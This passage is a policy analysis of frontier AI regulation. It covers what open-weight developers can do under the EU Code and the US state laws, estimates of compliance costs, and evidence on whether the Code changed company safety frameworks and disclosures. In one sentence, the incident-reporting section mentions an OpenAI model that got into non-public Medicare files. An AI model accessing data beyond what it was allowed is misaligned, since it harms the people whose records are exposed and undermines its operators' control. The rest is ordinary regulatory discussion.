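A developer that publishes its model's weights has broadly the same duties as one that keeps them private if the model is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk or covered by the American state laws. Some of these duties require much more control over the model than others.

An open-weight developer can fully meet the documentation duty. It can describe how it trained the model, publish a safety framework and write a transparency report as well as any closed laboratory can, and outsiders can check some of its statements against the model. The documents will go out of date as other people modify their copies, but the guidelines don't require the original developer to describe those changes. A project with scattered contributors may struggle to collect the information, though few such projects could afford to train a model this large.

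Open-source developers can also fully meet a duty to evaluate models before release, but their models have to pass a harder test. A closed laboratory may find that its model can explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen and still release the model, because filters on the laboratory's servers catch such requests. Downloaded weights come without those filters, and users can train away the model's own refusals. The open-source developer therefore has to find out what the model could do for someone trying to misuse it. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models this way in 2025. It trained a version of the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and published the original models' weights after concluding that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk.

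If a model fails a test, a closed laboratory can add safeguards and try again, but an open-weight developer may have no safeguard that survives fine-tuning and may have to keep the weights private. Open-source developers can fairly say that a strict enough test would amount to a ban on open release at the frontier. Whether that would be bad depends on what the test found. Amodei thinks the problem may be partly solvable, and cites research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separate modules.

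Before release, a developer can fully meet the duty of **weight security** by protecting the weights from theft and from leaks by employees. After release, there is nothing left to protect. The EU Code's security commitment therefore ends when the developer makes the weights publicly available, and it doesn't apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can already download. The state laws likewise require a developer to explain how it secures *unreleased* weights.

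Open-source developers can only partly meet a duty to report incidents. They can report what they learn and give users and researchers an address to write to, but they can't report incidents they never hear about. When an OpenAI model got into non-public Medicare files, OpenAI was running the model and presumably had records to examine. If a stranger had been running a downloaded model, its developer might have learned of the breach only from news reports, or not at all.

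The American reporting deadlines are less of a problem than they appear, because a developer that doesn't know about an incident hasn't missed the deadline for reporting it. Article 55 of the EU AI Act is more demanding because it also requires the provider to keep track of serious incidents.

An open-weight developer can meet a small part of the duty to monitor a model after release. It can read public forums, look at modified versions that people have uploaded and follow independent tests of the model. The EU Code includes similar methods, such as checking software repositories and known malware for signs of how people use a model. None of these methods shows what happens on a private machine, which is where somebody planning an attack would presumably run the model. If the developer also sells access to a version on its own servers, it can monitor those customers just as Anthropic can,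 but those who intend harm can avoid this monitoring by downloading the model.

Developers can't withdraw copies of an open-weight model that other people hold. They can delete the model from their own website and ask Hugging Face to do the same, which slows new downloads until someone uploads the file elsewhere. The law may not help either, since the common Apache licence grants permissions that the developer can't revoke. A recall by the European Commission, or the emergency shutdown order that Newsom's administration has proposed, could stop a hosted model within hours. For an open-weight model, either order would do little more than stop the developer from giving out further copies.

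### Whether irreversible release calls for more testing

Critics of open release argue instead that if developers can't monitor or withdraw a model, they should do more before releasing it to compensate. Amodei, for example, points out that developers can't withdraw released weights and says that testing should determine how much risk they add.

A simple formula shows the force of this:

value of a test = fall in the chance of missing a flaw × monthly harm × months until the harm stops

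Suppose a flaw would cause $1 million of harm a month, and an extra test lowers the chance of missing it from 10% to 5%. If the developer hosts the model and takes two months to fix the flaw, the test saves $100,000 on average. If the model is open and people keep using downloaded copies for two years, the test saves $1.2 million. The test is worth twelve times as much for the open model, so it makes sense to require more testing of open models.

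Open-source developers can partly answer this by arguing, reasonably, that the harm in the formula should include only what the new model adds. If people can already download a model with the same dangerous ability, releasing another changes little, and an expensive test would mostly delay a useful product. The benefits of open release also last longer, because nobody can take the model away from a hospital or small business that relies on it. The argument about added harm weakens as a model approaches the frontier, where it may be the first of its kind that anyone can download.

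The letter's signatories, like Masnick, also appeal to the history of open-source software, where public code has let many people find and fix security holes. The comparison works for flaws that hurt the user, since a company whose open model leaks customer data will want the repaired version and install it. It is much weaker for abilities that hurt other people, because someone who wants help with a virus has good reason to keep the old version.

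More testing can't replace control entirely. Evaluators test a model with the tools available at the time, and a year later better software may let somebody get much more out of the same weights. A developer can reduce this problem by releasing in stages. The EU Code's examples of safeguards include limiting access to vetted users and not publishing the weights at first. A laboratory could run the model on its own servers for six months, see how people misuse it, and only then decide whether to publish. Open-source developers would lose some time, but the public would get weights that had already been tested in some real use.

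Testing is also of little use unless participation is wide. Amodei accepts that it would have to be global, including China, because people can download a dangerous model just as easily no matter where its developer is based.

### Duties that follow knowledge and control

Slater suggests basing obligations on what each person or company knows and controls. He wouldn't exempt open developers, but he doesn't want developers to have a broad duty to police what others do with their work.

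His best example, from outside AI, is a 2025 California law requiring operating system providers to ask for a user's age at account setup and pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft could do that, but many versions of Linux, the free operating system, come from volunteers and may have no central accounts. After open-source groups objected, legislators revised the rules to exempt anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado did something similar. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, exempts most non-commercial open-source software and sets lighter duties for organisations that look after open-source projects.

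A blanket exemption like California's would suit frontier models badly. A few Linux users may escape an age check, but most children use devices from companies that must perform it. If a model can help to build a weapon, a single user may be enough to cause serious harm. Slater's principle would work better if legislators applied it to one duty at a time, roughly as follows.

| Duty | Original open-weight developer | Who else has knowledge or control |
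|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Fully | Modifiers, for their own changes |
| Evaluation before release | Fully, but with a harder test to pass | Outside evaluators with early access |
| Weight security | Fully, until release | Any partner that holds the weights before release |
| Incident reporting | Partly | Businesses that run the model |
| Monitoring after release | Partly, from public evidence | Cloud companies and others that host it for customers |
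| Withdrawal | Not for other people's copies | Websites that distribute it and companies that host it |

If the principle limited duties to what a developer knew, developers would have an incentive not to look for problems or read complaints. New York's reason-to-believe test for incidents partly addresses this. Legislators could go further by requiring developers to keep a working address for reports and read what they receive.

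The table's last column also has a gap, because when someone runs a model at home, only that person controls the copy, and no host can monitor it or switch it off. But the developer controlled the weights until it published them, and by then it could have known much of what the model was able to do. Slater's principle therefore supports a demanding test before release, which Amodei also asks for.

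## What compliance costs and who bears it

An open-weight developer can't recall downloaded copies of its model, however much it spends. Companies can meet most other duties if they spend enough, but few people have tried to estimate how much. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published estimate of what the EU Code or California's SB 53 costs a company. The available estimates are for an early draft of the AI Act, an early version of New York's RAISE Act, or other laws.

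A law's cost to a company is only what the company spends because of the law. If a laboratory employs 50 people to test its models and would keep 48 of them without any law, compliance costs it two salaries. A new company with no safety staff would have to pay for nearly everything the law requires. Estimates therefore depend heavily on how much of the required work a company was already doing.

### What a company pays for

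O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, distinguish administrative costs, such as paperwork, from substantive costs, such as redesigning a product. They also count opportunity costs, or what a company could have earned by using the same people and money elsewhere. Rules for frontier models can impose all three. Some compliance costs are fixed, meaning they don't grow with the size of the company, and others rise with each model it releases.

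| Part of the cost | Fixed part | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and legal work | Writing a safety framework, setting up incident reporting | New models, each with its own report |
| Evaluations | Building tests and hiring people to run them | The number of models and how capable they are |
| Outside audits | One audit a year in Illinois | How deeply the auditor looks |
| Security | Basic protection of weights and staff accounts | Stronger attackers, more data centres |
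| Delay | None | The number of releases and the sales each would bring |
| Loss of secrets | None | The number of documents and of people who hold them |
| Fines | None | Revenue in the EU, the number of violations in the states |

Companies pay some of the cost of incident reporting even if nothing goes wrong. Under the EU Code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. Somebody has to be on call to decide whether an event qualifies, regardless of how many models the company has.

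A company's legal work grows more slowly than the number of jurisdictions that regulate it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as "substantially harmonized", so a company that has written a framework for California can reuse most of it in New York and Illinois. Illinois stops its cities and counties from adding AI rules. The EU's requirements differ more. However, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code's safety chapter may shape expectations elsewhere, which would let companies reuse that work too.

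Outside audits are harder to price because hardly anyone sells them yet. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois statute describes "a profession that does not exist". The best available figures come from *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by former OpenAI policy chief Miles Brundage and colleagues. The paper defines four levels of assurance and estimates that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level, $1 million or more at the next, and several million dollars a year at the top two, all "with very high uncertainty". The Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, so its cost would probably be towards the lower end.

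The same paper gives reasons to expect audits to be expensive at first. Few people have the necessary expertise, and many of them own shares in the companies they would audit. Audit firms in other industries often treat a client that provides 10 or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. A specialist firm would struggle to stay below that share because there are so few frontier developers to work for. Auditors may also refuse the riskiest models for fear of lawsuits that would cost far more than they earn in fees.

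None of the estimates gives a price for security. The price depends mostly on which attackers a company has to keep out, since stopping a foreign intelligence service costs far more than stopping an ordinary criminal. But a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has good reason to protect it anyway, so much of this spending is not really a cost of the law.

Delay could cost more than all other compliance expenses combined. For a hypothetical company with $50 billion in annual revenue and a new model that would raise it by 5%, each week of delay costs about $48 million in sales, though the company might make some of those sales later. Neither the EU Code nor the state laws set a waiting period before release, so a company that tests its model during development may lose no time. Finding a serious problem in the last week may delay release by months, though the company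 might have chosen to wait even without a law.

Disclosure carries a security risk even when a company gives its documents only to officials. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage worried that requests for details of synthetic training data and forecasts of future capabilities could leave the EU's AI Office with an insecure collection of information that hackers would use to choose their targets. He wanted the EU to concentrate on what models can do, what goals developers give them, and how developers assess and reduce the risks, at least until the Office had shown that it could protect secrets. He was unsure about this recommendation because the public also has an interest in knowing how capable models are about to become.

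### The Future Society's estimate for the AI Act

The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, made the most detailed estimate of compliance costs for general-purpose models in December 2023, while EU negotiators were still arguing over whether to regulate such models. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put the cost at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, depending on the model's size. The estimate was based on Article 28b, the European Parliament's proposed version of the rules, because it was the strictest text under negotiation.

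The cost has three parts:

| Training operations | Internal evaluations | External evaluations | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1,414,000 | 0.07% |

For internal evaluations, the organisation assumed that a company would need five extra full-time staff for three months. Three would be operations or legal officers on €200,000 a year, and two would be researchers on about €425,000, the highest advertised salary it could find for such work. Three months' pay for all five comes to about €362,500. The organisation also assumed the work would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in training compute.

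An external evaluation of the smallest model would take a month. The company would pay for ten days of expert time at $3,000 a day, a flat €30,000 for the evaluator's other costs, and about €34,000 for its own staff's time. The total is roughly €92,000, to which the organisation added 10% because it assumed one model in ten would fail and need a second evaluation. For the largest models, it assumed three months of work and a 90% chance of failing the first time.

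The documentation figure is the same for every model. It comes from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which estimated the cost of a quality management system at about €330,000 and technical documentation at €20,000 to €30,000. That assessment covered high-risk AI systems such as hiring software, so almost half the estimate for the smallest model is based on costs for a different kind of product.

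The percentages fall steeply because training costs grow much faster than compliance costs. Between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, compliance costs rise by about 70% while the investment grows 33-fold, from €61 million to almost €2 billion.

These investment figures are on the high side. The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips, even though a company can reuse them for its next model, and added half of OpenAI's staff costs for 2022. It argued that frontier developers had to buy their own chips because cloud companies often couldn't rent them enough. Renting chips for 10^26 operations costs only about $140 million. With the same staff costs, the investment would be roughly €170 million, and compliance would cost 0.8% of that rather than 0.07%. A startup that trained a model with 10^25 operations on rented chips and had 20 employees on €200,000 each would be investing about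 €17 million. Compliance would add almost 6% to that, using The Future Society's figure of €981,000.

The estimate also leaves out some potentially large costs. It assumes that nine in ten of the largest models would fail their first outside evaluation, but it includes only the cost of a second evaluation, not the cost of fixing the model in between. It allows more than five months for internal evaluation of these models but doesn't count any revenue lost to the delay.

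Article 28b would have applied to foundation models of every size, but the final Act requires evaluations only for models with systemic risk. It also doesn't require providers of general-purpose models to have the quality management system that The Future Society priced. The provider of a model trained with 10^24 operations therefore avoids most of the €824,000. The Future Society priced only one of the basic duties that remain, the documentation.

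The estimate is probably too low for the largest models. The EU Code adds work that the organisation didn't price separately, such as security and monitoring after release. Companies also release new models more often than they did in 2023, and each one needs its own evaluation.

Higher training costs have offset some of this. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites Epoch AI research finding that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, counting only energy and hardware depreciation during the run. On that trend, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. An evaluation costing ten times what The Future Society assumed would still be a small part of that budget.

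### Estimates for American rules

Rinehart (2025) tried a different method in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. He took official estimates of the work that three rules would require, then told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours. Two of the rules were California privacy regulations, one on assessing risks to personal data and one on automated decisions. The third, which the US Commerce Department had proposed under President Biden, would have made developers of very large models report to the government every quarter.

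| Rule | Official hours per company, first year | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580, with Grok | 400–580, with Claude |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
| Federal reports on large models | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

Rinehart concluded that the models consistently predicted much higher costs than officials did, which suggested that governments underestimate the burden. This pattern broadly holds for the California rules in later years, but not for the federal rule, the only one of the three about frontier developers. For that rule, ChatGPT's answer was 16% below the official figure and Grok's was 14% above it. The official figure is also uncertain, because the department expected 5,000 hours of work in total from "between zero and 15 companies" and Rinehart divided by 15. With only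 five companies, each would need 1,000 hours, close to Claude's answer.

Language models have no first-hand experience of compliance work and were trained on much of the same text, so agreement among their estimates is weak evidence. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" and offers them as a check on official figures. He cites a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, that found one official estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

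In June 2025 Rinehart used the same method on New York's RAISE Act. His *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) estimates that a frontier company would need 1,070 to 2,810 hours to comply in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. This seems to be the only published estimate for the bill. Even at $395 an hour, a contract rate for software engineers quoted in his earlier article, 2,810 hours would cost about $1.1 million.

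The top of the range for later years may come from an arithmetic mistake. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, a published conversation with Claude that is probably one of the answers Rinehart used, gives 1,200 to 1,600 hours a year after the first, but the eight tasks it lists add up to only 800 to 1,115. It also gives a first-year total of 2,100 to 2,800 hours, but the tasks for that year add up to 1,900 to 2,600.

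The final act also dropped the bill's annual audit and whistleblower protections, which together account for 500 to 650 of the hours Claude estimated for the first year. Without them, the listed tasks come to 1,400 to 1,950 hours in the first year and 540 to 755 afterwards. The disclosure statement that New York now requires would add some time. None of these figures includes the safety tests themselves, stronger security or delays.

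The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis of the bill, covers only what the state would spend. The state's Department of Justice expected to pay about $1.1 million in the first budget year and $2 million a year after that, mainly for eight staff. The bill's supporters told legislators that its requirements were minimal compared with what large companies did voluntarily, but they gave no figure.

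The EU Code contains no estimate of its cost. It says only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

### Figures that belong to other rules

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites estimates that the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system and that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some types of system. These larger numbers often come up in debates about AI regulation, but both concern high-risk uses, for which companies have duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight that the frontier laws don't impose.

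The 17% figure dates from 2021, when the Commission's proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, so it can't include the cost of the duties in the EU Code. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion article about American state laws, uses the figure as a general estimate of what compliance adds to the cost of AI systems. Its examples are laws on hiring tools in California, Colorado and New York City. These laws may well be expensive for a small company, especially since the jurisdictions define their terms differently, but they provide no evidence about the cost of SB 53.

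### Brundage's assessment of the EU Code

In his review of the December 2024 second draft of the EU Code, Brundage judged that large companies could mostly meet the duties for models with systemic risk with at most about one more program manager, one more lawyer and one more engineer. He allowed that he might be somewhat wrong, but was confident that the number of extra staff was "certainly not several dozen".

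Three such people would cost roughly $1.4 million a year, judging by the budget of Brundage's institute. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that the institute was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $460,000 per person per year. Frontier laboratories often pay more, but even at three times that rate, three people would cost about $4 million a year.

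His estimate applies only to companies already taking reasonable steps to assess and reduce major risks. Most of the relevant companies had promised to do so, but a company that had neglected this work would first have to build a safety team. The estimate covers the safety duties but not copyright.

Brundage found one requirement that even large companies couldn't reasonably meet. For the highest tiers of risk, the draft set a target for companies to spend at least 75% as many engineering hours on drawing out a model's full abilities during tests as they spent on their largest project unrelated to safety. A laboratory with 200 engineers building its next model would need 150 for the tests. Brundage thought companies would have to nearly double their engineering staff or cut back sharply on other work, and suggested scrapping the target. The final Code doesn't contain it.

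With that target gone, his judgment is the most useful evidence available on the Code's cost to large companies. He knew from working at OpenAI how a laboratory does this work, and he freely criticised other parts of the draft. But he was writing about a draft, he isn't a lawyer, and he gave a judgment rather than a detailed calculation. He also favours more outside scrutiny of AI companies, and his job is now to promote it.

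The companies' later decisions fit his view but show less than some politicians have claimed. When Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed the Code, Gounardes and Bores (2025), the sponsors of New York's bill, argued in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that this disproved the claim that the best developers couldn't follow such rules. Signing is good evidence that these companies thought compliance was possible. It is weaker evidence of what compliance would cost, since the Code may have been the cheapest way to comply with the AI Act.

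Brundage worried more about waste than about the total cost. Companies already published system cards that covered much of what the EU wanted to know, and the draft didn't make clear whether they would have to rewrite them in a slightly different form. He feared that pointless paperwork would give safety a bad name inside companies and take time from people who should be doing the real work. One of his remedies was to let outside assessors join a company as "employees for a week" every few months and report to the EU themselves. An assessor who did this regularly would get faster at it, and a small company with no experience of writing such documents might find compliance much easier.

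### A worked comparison of costs and penalties

The published figures allow a rough estimate of a large developer's yearly costs:

yearly cost = fixed cost + number of new models × cost per model

The three employees in Brundage's estimate and a $600,000 audit would give a company a fixed cost of about $2 million a year. Evaluations would add about $1.15 million for each model trained with 10^26 operations, based on The Future Society's figures. The company would then pay a little over $3 million in a year with one new model and about $5.5 million in a year with three. These totals exclude security, delays and any repairs to the models.

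For simplicity, the illustration below uses a fixed compliance cost of $5 million a year for companies of three sizes. It also shows the largest fine each company could face under the EU AI Act, if the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to it, and the largest penalty under SB 53.

| Annual revenue | $5 million as a share of revenue | Maximum EU fine | Maximum SB 53 penalty per violation |
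|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.01% | $1.5 billion | $1 million |
| $500 million | 1% | €15 million | None |
| $10 million | 50% | €15 million | None |

The cost would be small for the largest company. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a study that found the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. (The match with the top of The Future Society's range is a coincidence.) At that rate, a company with a $5 billion payroll would spend $67 million a year on regulation, so another $5 million would be a modest addition.

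Few companies would ever have to spend 50% of their revenue on compliance, as the smallest company would. California's revenue test exempts a company of this size from the heavier duties, so this is more likely to happen in the EU, which has no such test. A startup with almost no sales is funded mainly by investors, so its total spending is a better measure than its revenue. If it spends $100 million a year, the same $5 million is 5% of its budget, which is still 500 times the largest company's share of revenue.

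The gap between the penalties matters most for the company with $50 billion in revenue. Ignoring the rules would save it $5 million a year. The EU's maximum fine is 300 times that, so even a 1 in 300 chance of paying it each year would cancel the saving. Under SB 53, it would take maximum penalties for five violations in a year to do the same. An executive who cared only about these sums would comply in Europe and might not in California. But the Commission will rarely impose the maximum, and a company caught breaking its own published promises in California could lose customers as well as pay the penalty.

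The EU's maximum fine exceeds the smallest company's annual revenue. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to impose the maximum, but the possibility could still alarm an investor.

### Who ends up paying

A company can try to recover the cost from its customers. If the largest company in the illustration raised all its prices by the same percentage to recover the full $5 million, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by a fifth of a cent. The same subscription would rise by 20 cents at the company with $500 million in revenue and by $10 at the one with $10 million. The smallest company couldn't charge that much more than its rivals for a similar product, so its investors would bear most of the cost.

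Customers are also worse off if a useful product arrives late or never. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a study which found that the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, drove about a third of the available apps out of Google's app store. The frontier laws are unlikely to have an effect on that scale, because the GDPR applied to a huge number of small developers, most of whom had little money for lawyers. Stricter rules could still add expenses that an estimate of paperwork would miss. In American nuclear power, for example, quality assurance requirements have added an estimated 23% to the price of concrete and 41% to the price of steel.

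Taxpayers cover the cost of enforcement in California, while New York and Illinois pass some of it on to large developers.

Some of these costs may fall as AI improves. O'Keefe and Frazier, who generally take opposite sides on how strictly to regulate AI, expect AI agents to take over much of the compliance work. Agents could run evaluations, search a model for flaws, track changes in the law and draft transparency reports, though they couldn't physically guard a data centre. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that legislators could write a rule now that takes effect only once AI tools bring the cost of compliance below a set level. This would protect small companies from high early costs, but the public would have to wait for the rule's protection, possibly while the risks grew.

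Automation would most reduce the costs of paperwork and testing, which the published estimates cover best. It would do much less to prevent the loss of secrets or delays when a test reveals a real problem. Companies would also have to check the agents' work, because they would still have to pay the fine if an agent passed a system that breaks the law. Marino and Lane, who propose software that continuously inspects AI systems and repairs any breach of the rules, warn that this would be the most costly error.

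## Whether binding codes change what companies do

Brundage expected large companies to need only about three extra staff for the EU Code's safety duties, because they were already doing most of the work. If a code mostly records what companies already do, it adds little to safety. A code that demanded much more would be a greater burden but could also improve safety more. Supporters are tempted to ignore this tradeoff and call a rule both easy to follow and transformative, while opponents are tempted to call it both pointless and crushing.

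The dilemma is less strict than it sounds, because companies differ and can change their minds. A rule that matches the habits of the most careful laboratory asks a lot of a careless one, and it may stop the careful one from cutting back later. What matters is this difference:

effect of a rule = what companies do with it − what they would have done without it

Comparing what companies did before and after a rule was introduced can miss its effect, because they might have changed their behavior without it. If competition would have pushed them to test less, a rule that kept testing at the previous year's level made a difference, even though the comparison would show no change.

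### How much companies already did

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared each measure in the safety section of the Code's third draft with the safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures in the draft's 16 commitments.

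The drafters had therefore taken most of their demands from what some companies already said they did. But most companies may have published nothing relevant to a particular measure, since five companies out of 13, for example, is only 38%. A relevant passage can also fall well short of the measure. A company that says it "may" consult outside experts has addressed external evaluation but has not committed to consulting anyone.

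The documents may also understate what companies did, since companies don't publish all their safety work. Stelling and colleagues did not assess legal compliance, and their matches don't carry over exactly to the final safety chapter, which has ten commitments instead of 16. Their result fits Brundage's view of the leading companies, but the Code could still require a great deal of the others.

A company that already follows a measure in broad terms may still have to change the details. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. A laboratory that has always given outside evaluators one week would need to start them earlier or release its model later. Evaluators may also need access to the model's written reasoning and to a version with minimal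 safeguards. After a serious incident, a signatory must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution.

### What the safety frameworks gained and lost

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed company safety frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies in March 2025, before the Code was final, and METR updated it in December. The table shows how many of the twelve frameworks contained each of nine elements.

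| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 9 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 | None |
| Safeguards for models in use | 11 | 12 | Cohere added |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | xAI added |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Nvidia added |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 | None |
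| Timing of evaluations | 9 | 9 | Meta added, xAI dropped |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | xAI and Nvidia added |
| Process for updating the framework | 12 | 12 | None |

Across nine elements, the twelve companies filled 84 of 108 possible entries (78%) in March and 89 (82%) in December.

This small increase can't all be attributed to the Code. Meta added an element despite refusing to sign, and xAI's March framework was only a draft, which the company would presumably have finished anyway. Many companies had also promised at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, before either law applied. The December comparison was made before SB 53 took effect and before the Commission could fine anyone under the AI Act, so it shows at most how companies prepared.

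METR's counts show whether an element is present, not how strong it is. For example, METR counts accountability as present in xAI's framework. But a November 2025 chart by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, shows no oversight body or audit function in what appears to be the same framework. Measure 8.1 of the Code calls for both, and xAI had agreed to sign the safety chapter only weeks before it published the framework.

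The chart showed weaknesses at other companies too. Meta's framework didn't make clear which leaders would decide whether to release a model. Google's framework named several internal councils but no channel for staff to report concerns. OpenAI's leaders could reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group, although a board committee could reverse their decision. Companies may have arrangements that they leave out of these documents, but judging by the documents alone, the Code called for the most new work in how companies organise themselves.

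The Code also covers risks that some companies had left out of their own frameworks. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, but three months later it agreed to sign the Code, which required it to assess a very similar risk. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the final Code came out. The timing suggests that the Code influenced Google, though Google may have had other reasons.

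A company that wrote its framework for the Code from the start would include more than many existing frameworks do. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, commits an imaginary developer to fully reassess its most capable model at least every six months, with some exceptions, and to estimate when its models will reach higher levels of risk.

OpenAI has since published its Frontier Governance Framework, which Nolan, in *OpenAI Mapped Its Safety Stack to the Law*, describes as a public map from the company's internal practices to SB 53 and the EU Code. Such a map may contain no new safety work, but it makes OpenAI easier to hold to account because an official can see which practice the company relies on to meet each duty.

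The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all expanded their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that the first four had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. A pledge of that kind could still count as a condition for halting development under METR's method.

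SB 53 may give companies a reason to promise less, because it penalises large developers for breaking their frameworks but lets them drop promises openly. A company that might later break a pledge is safer deleting it now. But the penalty is tiny for these firms, and competition explains their retreat from earlier pledges at least as well. Whatever the cause, SB 53 didn't prevent that retreat.

The EU Code is harder to escape in this way. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can't remove that commitment by editing their own frameworks. They choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Code requires them to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and the AI Office can challenge their choices.

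### Signatories compared with other developers

In June 2026 Dalerci, Michael and colleagues at Bundesdruckerei, the German government's printing and identity-document company, published *MÖVE*, a benchmark to help public bodies choose a language model. Part of it compares how much 13 developers disclosed about 39 models. Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, which had signed the Code, made 18 of the models.

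The researchers asked 21 questions about each model. They took 20 from the Code's requirements, mainly its standard documentation form, and the last was whether the developer had signed the Code. Two researchers independently searched the developer's website, model cards and technical papers for answers. For each question, a model got two points for clear information, one for partial and none if they found nothing, so the maximum score was 42.

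Signatories' models averaged 27.6 points and non-signatories' models 26.3. Dalerci and colleagues call the difference marginal and attribute nearly all of it to documentation of how people may use and deploy a model. The table converts their percentages into points and omits basic model identification, for which they give no separate figures by group.

| Area | Maximum points | Signatories | Others | Signatories' lead in points |
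|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 6 | 63.0% | 46.8% | +1.0 |
| Distribution and access | 6 | 76.8% | 84.9% | −0.5 |
| Architecture and properties | 6 | 93.5% | 100% | −0.4 |
| Training and data | 8 | 45.1% | 51.2% | −0.5 |
| Computation and energy | 6 | 5.6% | 16.7% | −0.7 |
| Signature of the Code | 2 | 100% | 0% | +2.0 |

The last row changes the result because signatories got two points for having signed, more than their lead of 1.3. Without that question, they would average 25.6 and trail the others by 0.7. They documented use and deployment better but disclosed less about training data and computation, which are among the things outsiders most often complain they can't find out.

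The benchmark can't show whether signing made companies more or less secretive. Fifteen of the 18 signatory models came out before the Code was published in July 2025, and their developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line with the Act. Google's two Gemma 2 models, from July 2024, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, from August 2025, all score 31 points.

The signatories and non-signatories are also very different developers. All four signatories sell access to models, so they need acceptable-use policies whether or not they sign anything. The non-signatories include research laboratories and small firms that fine-tune someone else's model and often publish little about how the original developer trained it. Many release open weights, which automatically reveals a model's architecture. Mistral alone made seven of the 18 signatory models, so its habits have a large influence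 on the signatory average.

The researchers also counted only public information. The documentation form is mainly for regulators and for firms that build on a model, so a signatory could follow the Code by completing the form, publish none of it, and still score badly.

A better test would measure signatories and non-signatories before and after the Code and compare how much each group changed. If signatories' scores rose from 25 points to 30 while the others' rose from 26 to 29, the extra two points would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of signing. MÖVE has only three models by signatories from after the Code's publication, which is too few for this test. Even a larger study would not measure the effect of the AI Act itself, because the Act applies to both groups.

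The highest score in the benchmark is some evidence that the Act matters more than signing the code. The developers of Apertus 70B, a Swiss open model from September 2025, designed it to comply with the Act from the start. It scored 38 out of 42 points, and lost two of the other four because its developers hadn't signed the code.

The Future of Life Institute's grades for companies fit this reading. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter and summer editions, while xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral signed the whole Code and came last of nine companies, with a score of 0.33 out of 4.3. The institute urged it to publish a full safety framework. Mistral could still be complying with the Code without a public framework, since signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office and only developers whose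 models pose systemic risk need one. Mistral also didn't answer the institute's survey, which probably lowered its grade.

### The AI Office's first four months

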